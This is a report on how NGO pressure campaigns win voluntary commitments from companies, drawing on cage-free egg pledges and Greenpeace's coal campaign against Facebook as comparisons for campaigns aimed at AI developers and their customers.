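# NGO pressure campaigns on AI developers and their customers

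## How a pressure campaign seeks a voluntary commitment

A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a company change by threatening its sales, reputation, staff, investors or legal position. The organisers are typically non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as environmental groups, animal charities and consumer or human rights bodies. They adapted many of their methods from trade unions and religious groups, as Woods recounts in *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts* (2019). They usually want a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company to do something the law does not require. A campaign's demand is the specific thing it asks the company to promise.

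Food retailers, clothing brands, banks and oil companies have faced such campaigns for decades, but AI companies are newer to them. An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI customer is a company or public body that buys a developer's models or builds products on them (someone who chats with ChatGPT at home is a user, not a customer in this sense). Campaigners can pressure either. A company is a secondary target if campaigners pressure it because of its dealings with the firm whose conduct is at issue, for instance as that firm's buyer, advertiser or distributor.

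The standard example is the campaign by the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, to stop the timber company Boise Cascade from logging old-growth forest. Few people buy a timber company's products by name, so RAN went to companies that sold or used the wood and paper: the copy-shop chain Kinko's, then the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. All three agreed to give up old-growth products. Boise Cascade, which now stood to lose part of its market, agreed to stop the logging. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, call this a market campaign, as opposed to a direct campaign against the firm. They note that a market campaign can also run upstream, against the banks that finance a project.

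### Why groups go to companies

Groups turn to companies for voluntary commitments, often because they have tried and failed to get a law, which would bind every firm in an industry at once and be enforced by courts and inspectors. After the Sierra Club, another American environmental group, failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards, its director announced, "we're going now to the customers." Baron and Diermeier cite Michael Brune of RAN as saying that companies had proved more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures. According to Resource Media's *Choke Points, Martini Glasses and Bad Guys* (2016), national and international gridlock led many climate advocates to turn to the private sector, using both incentives and pressure.

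The Stanford economist David Baron named this activity private politics. His *Going Head to Head* (2003) describes it as a strategic contest in which an activist tries to change a company's behavior without going through legislators or the authorities that enforce the law. The practice is older than the name. Balsiger's *Managing Protest* (2014) points to the long history of direct bargaining between firms and unions, and attributes the growth of private politics partly to the many companies that now operate across borders, where no single legislature has authority over them.

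Companies often prefer to write their own rules when they fear that a government will otherwise write stricter ones. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this behavior. When there is no active regulator, firms in the model change their conduct to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit. When there is an active regulator, firms change their conduct to pre-empt regulation, and private politics then benefits the firms and harms the activists. This result gives campaign groups reason to be wary of a pledge that a company makes shortly before a vote on a bill.

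### From demand to promise

Most campaigns follow similar steps, starting with a demand that outsiders can check. In 2000 Greenpeace attacked Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, over the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate) in its drinks machines. Coca-Cola promised to eliminate HFCs from its refrigeration by the Athens Olympics of 2004. An inspector can check which refrigerant a machine uses, and the promise had a clear deadline. Nobody could have shown that Coca-Cola had broken a promise merely to care about the climate. Groups that ask AI developers for written safety policies also want something they can check. The demand must also be one that the company can accept. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, thinks food companies are unlikely to change their practices drastically unless doing so also serves compelling economic interests.

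Baron adds that a good issue is easy to explain, morally significant to many people and attractive to the media. Campaigners can choose such an issue and still be wrong. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage installation, at sea. Greenpeace estimated that it still held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, against Shell's estimate of about 100, and later apologised for the error. Soon after Shell gave in, an article in *Nature* concluded that the environmental effect of sinking it would probably have been minimal. But a story about a company dumping its rubbish in the sea was much easier to follow than Shell's technical case.

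Even a group that wants to change a whole industry does well to target one firm, because motorists can easily avoid one brand of petrol but not petrol altogether. Rivals may also give in for fear of being targeted next. Baron's ideal target sells consumer goods that people can easily replace with a competitor's, and operates in many countries, so that its conduct in one can reduce its sales in another. When RAN wanted an American car maker to act on climate change, it chose Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to damage, other groups were already attacking it, and its chairman, Bill Ford, had a record of sympathy for environmental causes. RAN had to choose carefully because it expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, out of an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million.

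Many campaigners approach the company privately before going public. Youth Central, a guide from the state government of Victoria, Australia, advises young activists to write to the company first and stick to facts, since skipping this step sours any later negotiation. Sometimes the approach is enough, as when Lowe's agreed to RAN's demands before RAN ran any advertisements against it. In other cases it leads to collaboration, meaning private dialogue, technical help or partnership with the company and no public attack. The group Environmental Defense invited McDonald's to talks about its waste in 1990, and their joint task force produced 40 steps for cutting solid waste by 80 per cent. Pressure from other groups also played a part, since one had just pressed McDonald's into giving up its polystyrene sandwich boxes and several more were attacking it over other issues.

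If talk fails, the group threatens confrontation, meaning public tactics that harm the company or threaten to, such as protests, boycotts, critical reports and lawsuits. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who bring a demand and a threat, from cooperative ones, who bring expertise. Baron and Diermeier treat the confrontational campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a demand, a reward for accepting it and a harm for refusing. They say this resembles extortion, because the target ends up worse off whichever it chooses. The reward might be praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. It tends to be the weak part of the offer, because somebody has to keep auditing a seal and praise sells few products. The threatened harm has to be believable, and NGOs have an advantage here because they run many campaigns while most firms face few, which gives them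 more chances to show that they carry out their threats. RAN kept up a campaign against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it could see early on that significant change was unlikely.

Escalation also follows a rough pattern. Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* summarises work by Waldron, Navis, Karam and Markman, who divide it into three phases. In "initiation", activists argue that a practice common to the industry is no longer acceptable. In "translation", they hold a particular firm responsible. In "intensification", they increase the pressure by accusing it of hypocrisy and trying to rally opposition. The firm's replies also shift, from disputing the accusation to resisting the change. The process can take years or very little time. Greenpeace activists landed on the Brent Spar with nine journalists on 30 April 1995,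 and Shell abandoned its plan for the Brent Spar in June.

If the campaign succeeds, the negotiation ends in a public promise, and someone then has to check whether the company keeps it. Researchers and campaigners use the term "follow-through" for the share of promises that companies carry out by their deadline. Many groups also publish scorecards, which rank or grade companies against the same criteria. Hickmann and Prem (2021), in *Das Verhältnis von Nichtregierungsorganisationen und privaten Unternehmen*, find that NGOs, alongside their protests, increasingly draft standards with companies, help put them into practice and check compliance. The Rainforest Alliance, for example, inspects banana plantations for Chiquita. Oxfam America describes itself as a "critical friend" of the food companies in its Behind the Brands campaign. It does not call for boycotts because it believes they would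 hurt farmers and workers. It acts as a watchdog but also works with companies on carrying out their commitments.

### How the pressure reaches the firm

A company can survive without an NGO, so campaigners have to work through people it does need, most obviously its users. During the Brent Spar affair, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and by 40 per cent in some areas. Business customers are fewer and each matters more, as Boise Cascade discovered.

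Staff can object from within, as worker representatives on Shell's German supervisory board did publicly. In technology, Abdalla counts the end of Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, as a victory for worker activism, but finds such victories increasingly rare. Companies now retaliate more, and they write contracts that stop them from cancelling a project under pressure from employees. Investors can file resolutions. A resolution asking BP to phase out oil and gas production won only 7 per cent of the vote but attracted a great deal of publicity. Open MIC's *Campaigns* for 2024 and 2025 include a shareholder campaign at Alphabet, Google's parent company, over its data centres' energy use. Campaigners can also apply pressure through regulators and politicians, since a noisy campaign may interest them in an industry they had ignored.

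The press matters to all of these, because few users, employees or ministers will act on something they have not heard of. RAN avoids the word "boycott" because it concluded that it cannot easily prove to a company that a campaign has hurt sales. It targets the brand instead, with days of action of up to 100 demonstrations. Woods, who interviewed campaigners from 21 groups and examined 60 campaigns, found that they choose the threat to suit the company. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, they threaten the reputation of firms that care about public standing and use formal legal sanctions against firms that care mainly about profit. The actual damage from these tactics is less clear. Markman and his colleagues note earlier findings that publicity campaigns barely affect long-term profits, and suggest that executives yield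 because they fear exposure.

### How companies respond

Balsiger sorts companies' responses into six types. In avoidance, the firm ignores the demand or denies responsibility, as clothing retailers did when they blamed sweatshop conditions on their subcontractors. This often works, because activists prefer to pursue big firms and firms that show some willingness to respond. Acquiescence means accepting the demand, as the British frozen-food chain Iceland did when it became the first supermarket to eliminate genetically modified ingredients. Compromise lies between the two. When campaigners demanded socially accountable finance, large banks drew up the Equator Principles, which covered only project finance and left out the accountability mechanisms campaigners wanted.

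Some companies sidestep a campaign's demands by doing something good that nobody asked for. Walmart, for example, answered environmental critics by giving more to conservation programmes. Others counter-attack, which Balsiger calls confrontation, though the word can also describe campaigners' tactics. French retailers published an open letter questioning the legitimacy of anti-sweatshop campaigners, and Nike and Coca-Cola have sued activists who altered their logos. Finally, companies try prevention, mostly by watching the media and getting to know the NGOs. In Switzerland, Nestlé went further and placed an employee of a security firm inside a group that was researching a book about Nestlé.

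It can be hard to tell from outside whether a new company policy is acquiescence, compromise or sidestepping, because that depends on both the demand and what the policy contains. Balsiger also separates substantive responses from symbolic ones, in which a firm concedes in words but does nothing, and the two look identical when announced.

### A simple decision rule

The simple calculation below helps explain why a company would sign a promise it does not mean to keep. It uses invented numbers and a simplified rule made for this report, not a published model.

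Let p be the chance that the threatened campaign happens and D the damage it would do. Let C be the cost of complying with the demand. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes a broken promise, and R the penalty the company would then suffer. A company that refuses expects to lose pD. A company that signs can later either comply, at a cost of C, or break its word and expect to lose qR, and it will take the cheaper course. So:

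- it signs if pD is greater than the smaller of C and qR;
- having signed, it keeps its word if qR is greater than C.

Suppose that a campaign would cost a company 20 million dollars and has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead, so that pD is 12 million. Exposure as a promise-breaker would cost it 15 million. The results, in millions of dollars, depend on the other two numbers:

| Cost of complying (C) | Chance of exposure (q) | Expected cost of breaking the promise (qR) | What the company does |
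|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.5 | Signs, then breaks its word |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12 | Signs and keeps its word |
| 20 | 1.0 | 15 | Refuses |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.5 | Signs, then breaks its word |

The last two rows show the same company facing the same demand. Under perfect monitoring it refuses, because signing would leave it worse off than enduring the campaign, whether it kept the promise or broke it. Under weak monitoring it signs. Weak monitoring therefore makes promises easier to win but less likely to be kept, and a group that measures its success in signatures will not notice the broken promises until the deadline.

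For a company to make a promise and keep it, C must be smaller than both pD and qR. A stronger threat therefore cannot make up for poor monitoring. If pD in the first row rose to 100, the company would still break its word. With C at 10 and R at 15, the chance of exposure has to exceed two thirds. With C at 20, even certain exposure would not be enough, and the group must either find a heavier penalty or make the demand cheaper to meet, perhaps by offering technical help. The rule also gives a reason to press secondary targets. Home Depot could buy other timber (a small C) and had a famous brand to protect (a large D), while Boise Cascade had a large C and a small D.

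In the closest published model, by Baron and Diermeier, a firm concedes only if its profit after conceding, plus any reward, is at least its profit from carrying on as before, minus the harm from the campaign. Conceding means actually changing its practices, so the model does not cover hollow promises.

### What the rule leaves out

Managers' own beliefs, as well as their calculations, affect how they respond to a campaign. Some already agree with the campaigners, and an outside demand may give them an excuse to do what they wanted to do. RAN hoped, in part, that its campaign would do this for Bill Ford. Others refuse on principle to give in to coercion, whatever the consequences. Baron and Diermeier allow for both kinds of manager by assigning each target a probability of being "responsive".

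A firm that concedes alone takes on costs that its competitors avoid, so its true C is higher than the cost of compliance. If it expects the group to target those competitors next, it can expect the disadvantage to be temporary, and it may even help persuade them. After Citigroup yielded to RAN over the financing of environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same. Bank of America conceded at once, whereas Citigroup had held out for three years.

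A company that concedes may bring on the next campaign. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, a firm that activists think 80 per cent likely to yield faces a threat four times as large as a firm they think 50 per cent likely to yield, other things being equal. In *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron likewise concludes that soft firms have to do more than hard ones to keep activists away. One group may promise to leave a cooperative company alone, but it cannot make that promise for other groups. Companies therefore have a reason to look tougher than they are, for example by fighting regulations and lawsuits they might otherwise not contest.

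In 1997 BP set itself apart from other oil companies by calling for action on climate change and promising to cut its own emissions, and Greenpeace praised it. When BP later sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, a Greenpeace campaigner said that the company's green brand had prompted Greenpeace to hold it to its "implicit promises". In November 2002 BP withdrew from the group lobbying to open the refuge to drilling.

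## Cage-free eggs: pressing the companies that buy

Animal charities have spent two decades asking food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Few corporate campaigns have left such a full record of which promises were made, kept and broken, so this one is a useful comparison for campaigns against AI developers. At least one cage-free campaigner has since started campaigning against those developers. Much of the record comes from interested parties, though. The charities count their own victories, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for many of the campaigns and published several of the accounts of them.

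### The demand, and why it went to the buyers

A battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of paper, so she cannot walk or spread her wings. The charities ask a company to promise to stop using or selling eggs from caged hens by a stated year. This is a modest demand, since cage-free hens may never go outdoors. Pelos (2022), in *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?*, notes that they also run a greater risk of bone, beak and skin problems. They seem to die somewhat more often at first, until farmers learn to run the new barns. Pelos still concludes that cage-free housing is better for them.

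Egg producers own the cages, but charities have focused less on them than on the companies that buy the eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* says this is probably because few people know the producers' names. McDonald's, by contrast, has a well-known brand and buys billions of eggs a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), the four largest American food retailers have increased their share of the market from 13 to 33 per cent since 1990, so a pledge from one of them now covers many more hens. Restaurants, hotels and supermarkets were therefore secondary targets, as Home Depot was in the campaign over old-growth timber. Animal Charity Evaluators suspects that pressing producers as well would win more pledges and get more of them carried out, but it found no robust evidence for this.

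The charities had first tried to change the law. California voters approved a ban on battery cages in 2008. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States agreed with the egg producers' trade association to seek a national law requiring larger "enriched" cages, but the pork and beef industries lobbied against it and Congress refused to pass it. After the deal collapsed in 2014, the charities went back to pressing companies, and most of the large groups agreed for the first time to focus on a single demand.

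The charities targeted one sector at a time, as Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* describes, so that each company would see its competitors sign. In early 2015, the caterers Aramark and Sodexo pledged to switch to cage-free eggs. McDonald's made its pledge that September, and Taco Bell and Wendy's followed within months. By the end of 2016, the charities had pledges from all 25 of the largest American grocers.

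### A meeting at Carrefour

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American charity, met executives of the supermarket chain Carrefour at its headquarters outside Paris. He represented the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition The Humane League had founded that year, which now has 84 member groups in 72 countries. According to Open Philanthropy, Ross told the executives that if Carrefour refused to give up caged eggs, protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at its offices and shops. The alliance would also attack the company in adverts and on social media, and do its best to make the Carrefour name synonymous with animal cruelty.

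The two sides could not agree on a deadline that day, and Ross left feeling deflated. But they kept talking, with the help of L214, a French group that Carrefour already knew and that could run a large campaign in France. A few months later Carrefour promised to go cage-free there, and the alliance never had to carry out its threat. France's other big retailers soon followed.

Ross uses the alliance's standard pitch. If a company agrees, the alliance helps it draft a plan. If it refuses or will not meet, the members start campaigning wherever it operates. The Japanese restaurant group Toridoll ignored a request for a meeting but returned to negotiations after a short campaign. American groups worked in much the same way, and Open Philanthropy reports that many companies gave in once they saw the campaign plan. Companies that still refused faced street protests, undercover videos, adverts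 around their headquarters and, in the hardest cases, letters from Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling.

The same groups also offered a good deal of help. For years they held annual training sessions for companies' food buyers. They placed adverts in the grocery trade press praising firms that had signed, and filed shareholder proposals thanking companies for earlier animal welfare work.

### What "won by dialogue" means

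Chicken Watch, a public database of animal welfare pledges, records whether each pledge was won by campaign or by dialogue. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Corporate animal welfare campaigns* uses this data to report that dialogue won the vast majority. That alone does not show that talking to companies works better than attacking them.

The Carrefour case shows what is wrong with that conclusion. The company made its pledge in a negotiation, without a public attack, but its executives had heard in detail how refusing would hurt the company. Under the decision rule given earlier, the expected damage pD can lead a company to make a promise even if no damage occurs. The EA Forum entry itself suggests that companies agree "perhaps to avoid the negative publicity". The "perhaps" is fair, because a column with two possible entries cannot record what a company feared.

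The success rates of the two methods are not comparable either, because charities campaign only against companies that have already said no, and those companies are harder to persuade.

Some of the dialogue was friendly. Emre Kaplan, who runs a Turkish member of the alliance, recalls winning early pledges with a few emails and one or two conversations. Carrefour later approached the alliance of its own accord about cage-free quail eggs. But the Chicken Watch column doesn't show how many pledges were like Kaplan's and how many were like Carrefour's first one, so the total is not evidence for collaboration, if that means talks with no threat behind them.

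### How many promises companies kept

Animal Charity Evaluators counted over 2,750 corporate cage-free commitments by September 2025, of which companies had carried out about 1,400, or about half. Campaigners usually quote a much higher rate. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* reports the Open Wing Alliance's finding that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89 per cent a year before. According to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*, this figure is based on 1,147 companies.

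The 92 per cent rate covers only deadlines up to 2024, so it leaves out the largest group of pledges, the 1,116 due at the end of 2025. Companies that chose an early deadline may well have been those that found the change easiest. By September 2025, companies had reported fulfilling only 175 of the 1,116 pledges (16 per cent) and making some progress on another 298. They had reported nothing on the remaining 643, though they still had more than three months left and some silent companies may have kept their word. In January 2026, after the deadline had passed, the alliance was still quoting the 92 per cent rate.

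A cage-free pledge can also count as fulfilled while the company still uses caged eggs. In February 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated the airport retailer Lagardère Travel Retail for reaching 100 per cent cage-free worldwide. Lagardère disclosed that 38 per cent of its total in Asia consisted of egg credits, with which a company pays for cage-free production elsewhere to offset the caged eggs it still uses.

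The fulfilment rate also gives a café chain the same weight as a supermarket. Counting hens gives a lower figure. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) once estimated that the American pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70 per cent of the non-organic flock. On 1 July 2026 USDA (2026) put the non-organic cage-free flock at about 127 million, which is 56 per cent of the 225 million. The comparison is crude because the flock has changed size and some of those hens are out of cages because of state laws. It is still probably a better guide to what happened to American hens than the worldwide fulfilment rate of 92 per cent.

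The change has still been large. About 4 per cent of American hens were cage-free in 2008, and by May 2026 the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* put the share at about 48 per cent. Bollard and Buckland (2025) calculate in *Crunch time for cage-free* that American, European and British farms kept 150 million fewer hens in cages than a decade earlier, even though people in all three markets were eating more eggs.

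### Nine to 120 chicken-years per dollar

The researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated in 2019 that the corporate campaigns of 2015 to 2018 would affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. A chicken-year here is a year that a bird lives under the new conditions, not a year added to her life. The estimate covers chickens raised for meat as well as laying hens. For hens alone the range is 12 to 160. Pelos gives his formula:

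chicken-years per dollar = (chickens affected × follow-through rate × mean years of impact) ÷ cost

Every term on the right is uncertain. Few companies publish how many animals they use, so the number of chickens is a rough estimate. Šimčikas assumed a follow-through rate between 48 and 84 per cent, a range that includes the crude American figure of 56 per cent. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, but the top of the range for the result, 120, is more than thirteen times the bottom, 9. Most of the spread in the result must therefore come from the other terms.

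The "mean years of impact" are the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the campaign. If it would have dropped caged eggs ten years later anyway, the campaign should get credit for only ten years. Šimčikas also warned that his figures describe past campaigns and may not hold for future ones, which face companies that have already turned the charities down. Donors have still relied heavily on such numbers. Between 2019 and September 2021, corporate campaigns received nearly 60 per cent of the disclosed donations from major animal welfare donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good.

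### Did the campaigns cause the change?

Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that a rise in pledges after a rise in campaigning does not prove that one caused the other. Laws are the most obvious alternative explanation. The European Union's ban on battery cages took effect in 2012, although it still allows enriched ones, and ten American states have banned the cages, restricted the sale of caged eggs, or both. Bollard and Buckland, who work for the campaigns' main funder, concede that sales bans in seven states may be the main reason for the progress of laggards such as Walmart and Kroger.

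Sales in states without a cage-free law are a better test of whether the pledges worked. Costco, Amazon and Trader Joe's have stopped selling caged eggs even where the law allows them. Kroger has stopped only in the seven states that require it. So the pledge seems to have changed what the first three sell, while the law may explain nearly all of the change at Kroger. The two causes are not independent, since the same charities campaigned for the ballot measures, but a group deciding whether to spend its money on pledges or on bills needs to know which of them got hens out of cages.

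A few early pledges may also have made the rest inevitable. Fortune (2016) reported that when Target signed in January 2016, a Humane Society campaigner was already crediting McDonald's with starting a landslide. Open Philanthropy, whose first large grants for the campaigns came after the McDonald's pledge, admits that "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" by then. That possibility weakens the case for the later grants more than the case for campaigning, because campaigners had helped to win the early pledges too. The average return on a dollar is therefore a poor guide to the return on the last dollar, since the McDonald's pledge was worth far more than the two-hundredth pledge.

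Judging by the companies' own excuses, shopper demand was probably too weak to explain why every large grocer in the country signed the same cage-free promise within about a year. Kroger says that its customers' purchases of cage-free eggs have grown only slowly, and Walmart blames its customers as well as its suppliers.

The effect of egg prices is harder to assess, because high prices could have either slowed or sped up the move to cage-free eggs. Bird flu killed 151.2 million American table-egg hens between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). Prices soared, which gave retailers a reason to avoid more expensive eggs and gave producers record profits to spend on new barns. Rebuilding alone does not account for the growth in cage-free farming, since the cage-free flock grew by 16 per cent in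 the year to March 2026, while the whole table-egg flock grew by about 6 per cent (Agri-Pulse, 2026).

The campaigns very probably caused most of the cage-free pledges. The evidence that the pledges then led companies to switch to cage-free eggs is good for retailers that switched where no law required it, and poor for the big grocers that switched only where the law required it.

### Missed deadlines

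Walmart said in 2016 that it would meet the 2025 goal subject to "available supply, affordability and customer demand", as Fortune (2016) reported, and it later gave much the same reasons for missing it. In 2022 Kroger cut its target from 100 per cent by 2025 to 70 per cent by 2030. Target dropped its deadline in August 2024, citing bird flu and affordability. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize delayed its deadline by seven years. Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed their promise to reach 100 per cent.

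Bollard and Buckland reject the companies' excuses. Cage-free eggs cost American producers only 19 cents more per dozen, yet a Target in Chicago charged $1.70 more for them. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the price of its caged eggs in Chicago. US Foods and Chick-fil-A blamed bird flu, but had made little progress before it arrived. That excuse is weaker now that egg prices have fallen. A dozen cost $2.25 in April 2026, 62 per cent less than a year earlier. Barns take time to build, so lower prices in 2026 came too late to help companies meet a 2025 deadline, but Kroger could have set a new date for reaching 100 per cent. According to Animal Equality (2026), it had no plans as of May to eliminate cages entirely.

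In Asia many of the promises have barely begun to take effect. In November 2026 local advocacy groups compared the public reports of ten multinationals that had promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025, with findings given in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Unilever reports 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7 per cent in its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, and it is ending its global pledge. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. IHG, the hotel group, says that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels are "aligned" with its commitment and none of those in Greater China. "Aligned" includes hotels that serve no eggs, so the American figure is not the share of hotels serving cage-free eggs. Limited supply is a better excuse in Asia than in Ohio, but not a complete one, since Hilton reports 100 per cent cage-free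 eggs at its managed hotels in the Philippines.

The charities responded mostly with the methods that had won the pledges. In May 2026 eight Animal Equality activists chained themselves to the entrance of Kroger's headquarters in Cincinnati, and police arrested them and a mediator. Mercy For Animals pressed Kroger in Chicago and Atlanta at the same time. Activists also delivered nearly 200,000 signatures to Target. Scorecards became more common. In January the Open Wing Alliance (2026) published a list of "Rotten Eggs", restaurant companies that had not reported meeting their 2025 deadlines. In August The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) sorted food manufacturers into a Hall of Fame and a Hall of Shame. The Hall of Shame included Land O'Lakes, which had removed its policy.

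Publicly naming companies has not worked on all of them. Le Pain Quotidien was on the January list, and The Humane League was still asking supporters to write to its executives in September. Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, was also on the list, and its website no longer mentions the global goal. A company that has been publicly criticized once for breaking its word knows roughly how much the criticism hurts it, and may decide to accept that harm.

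### Conditions that helped

An auditor can see whether a farm has cages. Animal Charity Evaluators contrasts this with the Better Chicken Commitment, whose standards for chickens raised for meat are harder to explain and check. Some advocates doubt that many companies will carry out the commitment.

The charities also had hundreds of similar targets. They could use the same demand, the same pitch and much the same campaign plan on each, and they used every pledge to help persuade the next company. This works only where a few large firms do most of the selling. In India, many eggs are sold in informal markets, where there is no equivalent of Carrefour to persuade. In some countries, custom or law also rules out public protest against large companies.

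Companies could estimate what a promise would cost them. Farmers already knew how to run cage-free barns, partly because Europe had moved earlier and partly because smaller American pledges had created some supply. Buyers could also plan for a gap of 19 cents a dozen. Most of the companies that signed were household names with close rivals, much like Baron's ideal target. Once Carrefour had signed, its competitors did not want to be left selling eggs from caged hens.

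## Two campaigns against Facebook: coal power and hate speech

Facebook, which was renamed Meta in 2021, has faced two large pressure campaigns. In 2010 and 2011 Greenpeace pressed it to stop running its data centres on coal power, and won a vague promise that Facebook later strengthened. In July 2020 a coalition of American civil rights groups organised an advertising boycott over hate speech. The coalition persuaded more than a thousand companies to stop buying adverts but won few lasting concessions.

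### Unfriend Coal

In January 2010 Facebook announced that it would build a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, where the utility PacifiCorp relied heavily on coal. Because PacifiCorp burned the coal, Facebook was in effect a secondary target, though much more famous than the utility. On 19 February Greenpeace launched Facebook groups in English and Spanish asking the company to run entirely on renewable energy. By September the groups had about half a million members.

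Greenpeace attacked Facebook publicly before writing to it, whereas campaigns usually start with a private letter. In the letter, which Greenpeace (2010) published, its international director, Kumi Naidoo, asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to plan a phase-out of coal power, choose sites that could rely on renewable electricity alone, lobby governments for stronger climate policy, disclose the company's emissions and publish the plan. Naidoo also offered to meet.

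A Facebook spokesman replied in the comments under the letter. According to Greenpeace, he argued that the company, like everyone else, had to buy whatever electricity was available. Greenpeace analyst Gary Cook answered that this was not true of industrial-scale customers. Although Facebook could not rebuild PacifiCorp's power stations, Cook had a point, at least about future data centres, because the company could choose where to build them.

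In February 2011, Greenpeace made its demand more precise. It wanted Facebook to be coal-free by 2021 and to commit publicly by Earth Day, 22 April, according to KQED's *Greenpeace Urges Facebook to “Unfriend Coal”* (2011). Greenpeace warned that the campaign would "heat up" until Facebook had a public plan.

Greenpeace's timeline *Facebook Unfriend Coal* lists the campaign's tactics. Supporters posted 80,000 comments on one Facebook post in 24 hours, a world record. Greenpeace ran an advert on Californian television, and student volunteers met employees on their way to work in Palo Alto. In Ahmedabad, India, 600 pupils sat in a field in 38-degree heat beside a giant letter "f". Activists also visited Facebook's Dublin office, where staff brought them tea and coffee. None of this was a boycott, and supporters kept using Facebook because Greenpeace ran much of the campaign there. The campaign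 therefore threatened the company's reputation more than its revenue.

In April 2011 Greenpeace published a report on the energy choices of ten technology companies, estimating that Facebook got 53.2 per cent of its electricity from coal. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook “Friends” Renewable Energy* (2011) recounts that Greenpeace gave Facebook a D for transparency, an F for data centre siting and a D for its efforts to cut emissions. By Earth Day, Facebook had not made the commitment Greenpeace wanted. Later that year it announced a data centre in Luleå, Sweden, where hydroelectric power was nearby and the outside air was cold enough to cool the machines.

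### The joint statement of December 2011

On 15 December 2011 the two sides announced that they would work together, and Greenpeace ended the campaign. Greenpeace's *Facebook Final Agreement* (2018) preserves the text. It falls well short of the demands:

| What Greenpeace had asked for | What Facebook agreed to |
|---|---|
| An end to coal power by 2021 | A goal of running all operations on clean and renewable energy, with no date |
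| Sites that can rely on renewable power alone | A siting policy with a "preference" for access to clean power |
| Lobbying of governments for climate policy | Talks with its utilities, and joint work with Greenpeace to steer other companies away from coal plants |
| Disclosure of its emissions | Nothing |
| A published plan | A published goal |

The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook, Greenpeace call truce over ‘dirty data’* (2011) called the announcement "sparse in details but big on public-relations value for Facebook". Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* noted that it included existing projects, chiefly the Open Compute Project, through which Facebook already shared its designs for efficient data centres. Greenpeace promised to support that project and encourage other companies to join. According to Common Dreams' *Facebook Commits to Clean Energy Future*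 (2011), Greenpeace also placed an advert thanking Facebook.

This promise was weaker than the cage-free pledges because it had no deadline. But in August 2018 Facebook pledged to power its global operations with 100 per cent renewable energy by 2020 (Cook 2018, *Greenpeace Applauds New Facebook Climate & Clean Energy Commitment*). It also kept using the siting policy. Sierra Club's *Data Centers Work for Sustainability With or Without Federal Leadership* describes Facebook favouring sites with clean power and working with utilities on special tariffs that let large customers choose clean power.

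Greenpeace's campaign was not the only reason for Facebook's changes. Naidoo mentioned in his letter that Google had signed a long-term wind contract by the summer of 2010, so at least one rival had committed to wind power before Facebook promised anything. Luleå's cold air also gave Facebook a good commercial reason to build there. The siting policy is the change most likely to have resulted directly from the campaign, since it addresses one of Naidoo's five points and Facebook had just received an F for siting.

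### Grading the other technology companies

Greenpeace still graded Facebook during the partnership. *How Clean is Your Cloud?* (Cook, 2012), published in April, graded 14 companies on transparency, siting, efficiency and support for renewable energy. Facebook's grade for siting rose from F to B. Cook wrote that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were expanding without adequate regard to where their electricity came from, and gave Apple an F for siting. By July, Apple had made new clean-energy commitments. *A Clean Energy Roadmap for Apple* (Greenpeace, 2012) explains that Greenpeace rescored Apple at once without changing the other companies' letter grades, so a company that acted could expect public credit within months.

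The grades rested on uncertain data because Cook had to estimate how much power each data centre used. Amazon and Apple told him his estimates were wrong but gave him no other figures, so he published his own. Amazon was still complaining about false assumptions and inaccurate data when the 2014 scorecard came out, according to GeekWire. By early 2017 it had disclosed some details of its energy demand for the first time. The scorecards may have helped prompt this disclosure, since Greenpeace graded Amazon on estimates when the company withheld its own figures.

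The 2017 edition covered nearly 70 websites and apps. Apple, Facebook and Google received an overall grade of A, Microsoft a B, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, a C (World Economic Forum, 2018). By then nearly 20 internet companies had committed to 100 per cent renewable energy, and Greenpeace credited Facebook, Apple and Google with doing so first.

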